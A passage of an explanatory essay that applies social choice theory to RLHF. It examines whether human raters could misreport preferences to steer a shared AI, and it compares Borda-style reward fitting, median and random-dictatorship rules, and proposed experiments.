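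To find out, researchers would need to identify three people in each constituency: the actual winner, the winner if everyone had voted honestly, and the Condorcet winner. The British Election Study already asks people to score the parties from 0 to 10, which gives a rough ranking. Herrmann and colleagues estimated only how many people in each constituency preferred each party, but a similar model could estimate how many held each ranking, and so who would win each head-to-head contest. The scores should come from interviews early in the campaign, before people have a reason to talk themselves into liking the candidate they plan to vote for.

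## How feedback to a shared AI differs from a vote

Voters choose among a few parties and parents among a few schools, and they often have some idea of which party could win or which school their child could get into. A person who rates a chatbot's answers usually sees two of them, marks the better one and never learns what effect that had. This makes strategic reporting harder, whether it would improve the collective decision or worsen it. But the usual way of combining the marks gives raters much the same reason to misreport as a Borda count does.

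### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree and fit one reward model to them, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count.

One of their examples has three possible answers, with the utilities below.

| Share of raters | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c | Ranking |
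|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |

Answer a has the highest average utility, at 6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c. It is also the Condorcet winner, since 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others.

Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. Let p(a, b) be the share who prefer a to b, let rₐ be a's score, and let σ(x) be the predicted chance, by the usual formula, that an answer wins when its score is x higher. For the pair a and b, a small increase in rₐ changes the logarithm of the likelihood that fitting maximises at the rate p(a, b) − σ(rₐ − r_b), which is how often a really beats b minus how often the scores predict it will. The pair a and c contributes a similar term. At the best fit the two terms add up to zero, so

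σ(rₐ − r_b) + σ(rₐ − r_c) = p(a, b) + p(a, c)

The right-hand side is a's Borda points per rater. A rater prefers a in both pairs if they rank it first, in one if they rank it second, and in neither if they rank it last. The sums are 1.2 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.5 for c.

The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores. If b scores higher than a, the scores predict that b beats a more than half the time, and that b beats c more often than a does. The answer with the most Borda points must therefore have the highest score. Here b's score is about 0.15 higher than a's, so an AI that always gave the top-scoring answer would give b instead of the answer that is best by both standards, even though the comparisons were honest.

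Misreporting could correct this. If 11 of every 100 raters, all supporters of a, marked c above b, b's sum would fall to 1.19 and a would come first. If between 21 and 39 did so, a would come first no matter how the other 40 raters replied.

The proof assumes that developers choose pairs at random, have unlimited data and use a reward model that can give each answer its own score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may fail when some pairs come up more often than others. For instance, if raters never compared b with c, a would have the highest score, because it beats both b and c by 60 to 40.

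Developers could also apply a different rule to the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons contain enough information to apply some rules based on majority comparisons. But they prove that no method can always find the answer with the highest average utility from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how much each person cares.

### Two camps and a style nobody likes

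In the 100-voter Borda election, two camps ranked each other's favourite last and elected the option that 95 voters liked least. The same could happen with a reward model. Suppose 48 raters want blunt answers, 47 want warm ones, and all 95 like evasive answers least, while the other five like evasive answers best. Supporters of blunt answers would only have to lie by marking evasive answers above warm ones. If the other camp likewise marked evasive answers above blunt ones, evasive answers would get the highest score.

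They would lead blunt answers by only about 0.05, but they would also beat both alternatives in a majority of the recorded comparisons. Switching from the Borda count to a majority rule would therefore not help.

This result needs several conditions:

- As in the election, nearly everyone in both camps must lie, though the required share falls when there are more than two popular styles.
- Raters must recognise the rival style and believe that evasive answers have no chance.
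- Evasive answers must appear in the comparisons. Developers often draw both answers from the model they are training, so a style it never produces cannot gain.
- The developer must train the AI towards high scores without noticing the problem in tests or correcting it with other kinds of training.

A milder version can happen with far fewer liars, because a model can give different answers on different occasions, while an election has to choose one winner. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to use each style, and training leaves it using each in proportion to e raised to that style's score, as can happen when developers penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. About 3% of answers would then be evasive if every rater were honest, 17% if 24 raters in each camp buried the rival style, and 36% if all 95 did. The harder the developer trains for high scores, the closer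 the result comes to that of an election, with the model using only the leading style.

### What raters don't know

Raters see no polls, so they often can't tell which styles are front-runners. This makes burying less likely, because they don't know which rival to mark down. It also makes helpful compromises less likely, because raters who don't know their favourite is hopeless have little reason to switch to an acceptable alternative. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accepts that ignorance of other people's preferences, or of the rule, may reduce strategic feedback. But it compares relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy to keep a computer secure, because developers often can't guarantee that people will stay ignorant.

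Few raters probably know how developers turn their marks into scores, which also makes deliberate harm less likely. But the most useful lie under the Borda count is easy to explain, so one informed person could teach it to many others. If only one camp learned it, that camp could gain at the other's expense, the way informed parents in Boston could take places from families who ranked schools honestly.

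A shared AI has many more possible answers than an election has candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategy-proofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the result is a way of scoring them instead of a single winner. Having so many alternatives does make it harder for raters to work out which false rating would help them. However, raters may care mainly about a few broad choices, such as whether the AI is blunt or warm, which would make the list of options short again. And if the developer trains the AI to seek the highest score, the scores still determine which answers win.

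Raters also have little chance to respond to each other before training. They get no warning like the laboratory polls that showed the least popular candidate ahead, so if many of them misreport, a bad result is more likely to reach the finished model. That result may not last if feedback continues after release. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes platforms that keep collecting ratings and corrections as people use them, and users who suddenly started getting many evasive answers would have good reason to rate them poorly.

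Finally, voters all see who won, while each rater sees only their own conversations. A rater can't easily tell whether a false mark worked, which should discourage misreporting, as hiding the other votes did in the Bonn committees. But other people may not notice the damage when a manipulation succeeds.

The retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o shows what can happen when users can see the outcome of a decision that affects them all and know part of the rule behind it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and users protested. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored it for Plus subscribers and promised to "watch usage to determine how long to support it", as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. Anyone who wanted to save GPT-4o then had a reason to use it more than they otherwise would.

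OpenAI later set a retirement date of 13 February 2026, and users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model each day. The protesters campaigned openly and apparently meant what they said, so the protest is evidence that users will organise to influence a shared AI, but not that they will give it false ratings.

### Pairs, policies and questions nobody asked

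Voters under the Borda count rank every option, but AI raters judge only the pairs that the developer shows them, which limits their chances to misreport. Supporters of blunt answers have a reason to bury a rival in only one of the three possible pairs of styles, the choice between warm and evasive. The other two pairs include the blunt style, so supporters help their favourite by judging honestly.

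But if a style rarely appears, a few false marks can change its score a lot, because there are few honest marks to outweigh them.

When there are only two possible answers, lying can't help, even for people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The poorer students, who need the information, can only mark a response that includes it as better, which is their honest answer. This kind of feedback therefore can't produce the gains that Lehtinen found from strategic voting, where misreports reveal how much people care.

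Ratings on a scale let people exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests that a natural strategy on a scale from 0 to 10 is to report a higher number than one believes.

Feedback also shapes an AI's policy, or how it answers many different questions, whereas an election settles only one. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study an AI that chooses between two answers to each question. If it decides each question by a separate majority vote, no one can gain by reporting dishonestly, as in an election with two candidates.

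They also show that ordinary pooled feedback can approach a strategy-proof rule if raters always mark the answer they prefer, each rater has the same weight on every question, and the AI gives each answer as often as the fitted scores predict. On average, this has the same effect as choosing a rater at random and following that person's wishes. A rater who marked a disliked answer as better would then only make the AI give it more often.

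The three-style example shows the same thing. If the AI only chose between two styles at a time, and chose each as often as its score predicted, a false mark for evasive answers would replace some warm answers with evasive ones, leaving supporters of blunt answers worse off. They gain from burying only when the developer looks for the highest-scoring style among all three. Whether a varied policy makes harm less likely therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores.

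False reports can also affect questions that nobody asked the raters. As Dai and Fleisig explain, a reward model must score new answers as well as those that people have compared. Suppose some raters want an AI to favour one side of a debate about taxes, so they mark down well-sourced answers that support the other side. The reward model may then give lower scores to answers with sources in general, including answers about medicine, even though the raters might not want that.

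A few false marks can influence a very large number of answers, which makes harm more likely. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of influence in a formal model where one rater can do great damage. But honest marks spread in the same way, so accurate comparisons on medical questions could offset the damage. The risk is greatest on subjects where developers have collected little other feedback.

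### Careless raters and honest ones

Many raters are paid workers who mainly want to do the job acceptably. Others are ordinary users who click on an answer while doing something else. Unlike some voters, then, raters may not be trying to advance a cause. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters.

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that nothing obliges these users to choose carefully. They model each user's chance of choosing the first answer as

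½ + η(p − ½)

where p is the share of people who prefer that answer and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a fully attentive user chooses it 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60% of the time, and one who pays no attention 50% of the time.

Carelessness of this kind does much less damage than burying. If all the raters in the example with answers a, b and c were half-attentive, the sums would change from 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5 to 1.1, 1.15 and 0.75, which are closer together but in the same order. The order could change if supporters of one answer were more careless than the other raters, since their preferences would count for less.

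Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model to find out which users are careless. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, so developers can keep their ratings and discard the others. This would not reliably catch strategic raters, who may pay close attention and lie only when a rival style appears.

Cai and Li note that some reward models apply rules or use a language model as the judge, so human comparisons are not the only source of reward.

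### Evidence from people who train AI

There seems to be no direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that real raters or users choose the answer they like less to steer an AI. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* states that recent studies find selfish workers may misreport to gain influence or money, but this doesn't show how often they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a hypothetical example of raters who promote their own political narratives.

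The closest evidence comes from experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some players that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five studies, these players changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it later. They still behaved differently in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI.

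This looks like strategic reporting because people seem to have given up money to influence an AI, but their motive is uncertain. The researchers did not ask about people's motives or strategies, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis. Kool suggested that players might have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about future consequences.

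A later experiment separated these explanations better. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI to respond to proposals. For some, these would include their own proposals in a later session. To earn as much as possible, people should have accepted unfair offers, both to get the money and to teach the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. Instead, they rejected unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool concluded that people relied more on intuition than on calculating their own gain.

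Many people may not think about how an AI will use their choices. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read how this would work. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, longer explanations didn't increase reading time or change behaviour more than short ones did.

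These results support the view that most everyday feedback is not strategic. They also suggest that a small, well-informed group could have a distinct influence on the data, though in these experiments that group pushed for fairness rather than its own profit. The game differs from rating chatbots because players were not trying to outweigh rival raters who wanted something else, so it can't show whether people would give dishonestly low ratings to a style their rivals prefer.

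A developer could test this by telling a random half of its raters which styles were leading and how it combined their marks, and telling the other half nothing. Both groups would compare the same answers for the same pay. If the informed raters more often marked an unpopular style above the main rival to their favourite, that would be good evidence of burying. If the two groups gave the same marks, something other than ignorance of the rule would be keeping raters honest.

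## What strategic raters could do to an AI's target, and what prevention costs

Suppose a million people rate an AI's answering style from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the average. If 2% of them, or 20,000 people, add five points to their honest ratings, the average rises by 0.1. That is enough to lift a style with an honest average of 6.00 above one with an honest average of 6.05. If half of the 20,000 add five points and the other half subtract five, the average doesn't change. If each of them tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract, the average typically changes by less than 0.001.

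More raters would shrink only the effect of the coin tosses. Among a hundred million people, 2% who all lean the same way still move the average by 0.1.

Raters' answers can be skewed in the same direction without any plan. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were skewed in a systematic direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may reflect real differences of opinion between consistent and inconsistent raters, but the inconsistent raters' answers clearly did not cancel out.

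A developer could use the median, or middle rating, instead. Someone who honestly rates a style 7 when the median is 5 can't raise the median by reporting 10, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A shared mistake can still move the median a long way if opinion is split. Suppose 505,000 people rate a style 2 and 495,000 rate it 8. If 20,000 of the first group misread the scale and answer 7, the median jumps from 2 to 7, while the average rises by only 0.1. Nobody in that group would do this on purpose, since they wanted a low rating.

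### One rater against everyone else

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied what raters could gain by lying in comparisons. In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers chosen by the developer. Each answer has d features, such as brevity or friendliness, and each rater privately gives each feature a weight. An answer's reward for a rater is the sum of its features, weighted this way. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

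Honest raters follow the usual RLHF formula, so they pick a slightly better answer only slightly more than half the time. Strategic raters choose as if their weights were different. They can't state a weight directly, but they can exaggerate one by choosing consistently. A rater who picks the friendlier answer every time will seem to care a great deal about friendliness.

The researchers showed that raters can manipulate two existing methods for handling disagreement, one of which maximises total reward. In their example, answers have two features, which we can call brevity and friendliness. Answer a has ½ of each, while answer b has ¾ of brevity and no friendliness. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, answer a totals 1 and answer b totals ¾, so the method chooses a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike friendliness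 as much as they like brevity, answer a's reported total drops to ½ and the method chooses b. Rater 1 then gets ¾ instead of ½, and rater 2 gets nothing.

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. Suppose rater 2 now gives both features a weight of ½. Answer a is worth ½ to each rater, while b is worth ¾ to rater 1 and ⅜ to rater 2, so the method should choose a. If rater 1 tells the same lie as before, a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, and the method chooses b. This defeats the method's purpose, because the worst-off rater's reward falls from ½ to ⅜. But the total reward rises from 1 to 1⅛, so the lie improves the outcome by the utilitarian standard.

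Their worst case involves a feature that nobody cares about. In a version with 101 raters, the largest weight anyone can report is 1. A hundred raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.01 each, and the last cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer a scores 0.99 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer b scores 0.1 for humour and 0.995 for rhyme, which no rater values. If everyone reports honestly, a wins with a total of 0.99 against 0.1. If the last rater claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, b's reported total is 0.995 and b wins. The group's true total falls to 0.1, all of which goes to the last rater. If b's humour score were close to zero, the true total would be too.

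This works only because the hundred honest raters care so little that their combined strength of preference barely matches the maximum one person can claim. With a million raters, each of the others' preferences would have to be roughly a millionth as strong as that maximum.

The damage each liar can do is limited, even when people care more. Let C be the largest reward, positive or negative, that anyone can report for an answer. One liar can change the reported gap between two answers by at most 2C. If the developer chooses the answer with the highest reported total, everyone else combined can lose at most 2C, however many they are, so a lone liar can ruin the result only for a group that had little to lose. If 20,000 people in a million lie together, the others can lose about 0.04C each, so a coordinated 2% can do some harm to any group.

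### The price of a strategy-proof method

Cities that wanted families to rank schools honestly could adopt deferred acceptance, but AI developers have no ready-made way to get honest feedback from raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof training method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare.

The proof treats the training problem as an election, where Gibbard's theorems show that the only rules that prevent strategic reporting are dictatorships, choices between two fixed options, and lotteries over these. A dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and a lottery can do just as badly. Suppose a million raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, but share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone. All other answers are worth almost nothing to them. Choosing a random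 rater's favourite always gives an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice would be worth nearly a million. Choosing between two fixed options doesn't help, because with enough possible answers the pair will rarely include the shared one.

But lying isn't much of a threat to this group. If raters scored answers from 0 to 1 and the developer added up the scores, the shared second choice would win if everyone scored honestly. No single rater could change that result by lying, so honesty would already be an equilibrium. Using a strategy-proof method would lose almost all of the group's welfare to prevent lies that no single rater had a reason to tell.

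### The pessimistic median

To avoid such losses, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small temptation to lie and restrict the kinds of problem their method has to handle. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
3. For each feature, find the medians that could result from taking one plausible set of weights from each rater.
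4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, so that making answers as brief as possible, for example, doesn't limit how thorough they can be. Real features often conflict.

When the assumption holds and the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. For example, if the median weight on friendliness is positive, the AI becomes as friendly as possible, and if it is negative, as unfriendly as possible. A rater who wants a friendly AI can't change the median's sign by exaggerating a positive weight, and reporting a negative one can only push the AI away from what that rater wants.

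In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error could change a median's sign, so raters still have some reason to misreport. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also be varied enough to reveal the rater's view of every policy that a lie might produce. The remaining incentive is to exaggerate one's true preference, and this provably doesn't weaken the guarantee about the result.

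That guarantee limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ c₁ √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c₂ g k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants, and g is larger when the comparisons reveal less about the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as more raters join. The second term comes from estimating each rater's weights and grows with the number of raters unless each makes many more comparisons. To keep this term constant, n must grow slightly faster than k².

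In the table, c₁, c₂ and g equal 1, there are 15 features, and the chance of failure is 5%. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to keep the second term at 0.1. Since the true constants are unknown, only the growth from row to row means much.

| Raters | First term | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 23 million |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 2.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 270 billion |
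| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 3.2 quadrillion |

In four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, people made between 45 and 480 comparisons each on average.

The method probably needs far fewer comparisons than the table suggests. Kleine Buening and colleagues' formula keeps the factor of k even when all the raters have identical preferences, though a million people who agree should not be harder to learn from than one. The factor appears because their proof replaces raters' estimated weights with the true ones, one rater at a time, and adds up the largest change each replacement could cause. But if every estimated weight is off by at most some amount, the median is off by at most that amount too, however many raters there are. If the comparisons cover every feature well, this reasoning would cut the requirement for a million raters to somewhere between 3,000 and 50,000 comparisons from each,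 using the same constants. That is still many more than people usually provide.

The first term has a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. This is true when preferences are symmetrical around the average, but not in general. Suppose 51% of raters like jokes slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 49% hate them, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is about −0.44, no matter how many raters there are. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration, but for the same reason the result doesn't reflect how strongly the 49% dislike jokes. The method would therefore fill the AI's answers with jokes, although total welfare would be much higher without them.

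### Following a rater chosen at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer already knows each person's reported weights, so they can study the rule for combining the weights separately from how to estimate them. Their main strategy-proof example is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would want. They proved that a single model that gives different answers on different occasions can match the average result exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to build a separate model for each person.

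Random dictatorship can also lose almost all of the possible welfare in the worst case, when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The researchers estimated people's weights from their choices and calculated how much welfare the rule would lose with these real preferences. They measured welfare as the improvement over choosing between two options with a coin toss.

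| What people chose between | Share of best possible welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split. The rule lost less when more people agreed.

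These losses are large but far below the theoretical limit. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, so a rule that kept only 1/k of the best welfare, where k is the number of people, would have kept 0.04%. Random dictatorship kept 74%. This calculation assumes that people chose honestly and that the estimated weights capture what they care about.

The losses also don't measure what a developer would give up by switching from ordinary RLHF, because ordinary RLHF doesn't reach the best possible result either. Ordinary RLHF is equivalent on average to following a random rater under certain conditions, one of which is that raters always mark the answer they prefer. Under those conditions, the developer would give up nothing by switching.

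When honest raters are less consistent, ordinary training gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a rater always gains by marking answers as if their preferences were stronger, and that they always gain more by exaggerating more. If every rater did this, they would all end up marking their preferred answer every time. The marks would no longer reflect how much anyone cared, but ordinary training would then be close to strategy-proof.

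### Limiting what a group can gain

A developer could instead allow some manipulation and limit how much any group gains from it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method that aims to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons between pairs don't fully reveal that share, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is answer i will choose it in every pair, so the share who rank it first can't exceed i's result against its toughest rival. The method calculates this limit, uᵢ, for every answer and gives each answer with probability

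πᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. If a group makes up a share w of raters, no lie can raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. For 2% of raters, that limit is 51%, which is not much protection. A tighter limit, u/(u + 1 − w), depends on how the favourite does in its toughest comparison. If that figure is 10%, the same 2% can't raise their favourite above about 9%.

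In the earlier example, 100 raters split 48, 47 and five between blunt, warm and evasive answers. Suppose the last five prefer blunt answers to warm ones. With honest marks, the AI would be blunt about 50% of the time, warm 45% and evasive 5%. If only the supporters of warm answers bury blunt ones by marking them dishonestly low, the share of warm answers rises to 47%. Under ordinary training that always picks the top-scoring style, the same lie would make the AI always warm instead of never warm.

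But if both camps bury, evasive answers make up 35% of the total, more than either of the others. The guarantee limits what one group can gain but doesn't prevent the damage when rival groups all lie.

An and Du suggest modelling the differences between raters explicitly, so that nobody can exploit the average. Kim and colleagues' method partly does this, without using information about which group each rater belongs to.

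### When there is a fact to check

Developers can do more when raters are judging facts. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, workers state how likely one answer is to be correct. The platform later finds out whether it was, and reduces each worker's influence in proportion to the squared error of their report. For example, a navigation app might ask whether a road is congested and check the replies against pavement sensors.

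Workers do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60%, and 0.40 from reporting 100%. The platform gradually learns which workers to trust. Over T rounds with N workers, its total squared error exceeds the best worker's by at most 3√(T log N / 2). With 50 workers, this bound averages 0.42 per round after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1.

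The median does badly here because it can't give extra weight to the worker who is usually right. But the reweighting method doesn't work when raters disagree about values, since no sensor can measure whether an AI should be blunt or warm. Treating the majority's view as the truth would reward people for predicting the majority. The proof also assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. Someone who wants the AI to favour a particular political party might submit a false report that works now, even if it reduces their influence later.

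Payments could encourage honest answers to subjective questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. One adapts auction rules that charge participants for the loss their reports cause others. The other, peer prediction, uses payments to draw out honest opinions that can't be checked immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real uses, and charging millions of ordinary users for their ratings would be difficult.

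### Are the worst cases typical?

The worst cases show which guarantees are impossible, but they are weak evidence of how much harm strategic raters usually do. The example with rhyme works only if honest raters are almost indifferent. The proof of the 1/k limit requires a million people to share a second choice that none of them ranks first.

Kim and colleagues provide one of the few figures for the average gain from misreporting. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to simulate 100,000 comparisons at a time, then calculated how much a group with the same favourite could raise that film's probability by misreporting. The average gain was about 6 percentage points under ordinary RLHF, about 1 point under a method based on maximal lotteries (a voting rule that uses chance when no option beats all the others), and less than 0.1 points under one version of their own method.

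Even under ordinary RLHF, then, most groups could gain little, though a group can gain 100 points by changing the winner once. Protection against manipulation made the recommendations less popular. People preferred the film recommended by the most proportional version of Kim and colleagues' method to a randomly chosen one 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary RLHF. The experiment used a computer to do the manipulating, and it didn't measure how much everyone other than the manipulators lost.

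An experiment with real raters could measure the average effect on welfare. Researchers would first pay about 2,000 people a flat fee to rate a wide range of chatbot answers from 0 to 10. No AI would be trained on these ratings, which would define the aggregate target. The same people would then compare pairs of answers to train an AI. A random half would receive another flat fee. The rest would learn how the developer combines the comparisons, and would earn a bonus if the finished AI gave answers they had rated highly in the first stage. Researchers should not tell them about the bonus until after the first stage, because they might otherwise misreport their ratings too.

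The researchers would mix the two halves in different proportions, with strategic raters making up 2%, 20% or all of the total. In some mixtures they would choose the strategic raters at random, and in others from people who wanted the same thing. They would train small models on each mixture using ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the pessimistic median, then score every model by the private ratings from the first stage.

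Comparing ordinary RLHF with and without strategic raters would show whether misreporting moved the AI towards its target or away from it. If misreporting did harm only when the strategic raters wanted the same thing, developers would do better to look for coordinated groups than to replace their training method. If ordinary RLHF with strategic raters still scored higher than the strategy-proof alternative, switching to that alternative would lower the score more than the misreporting did.
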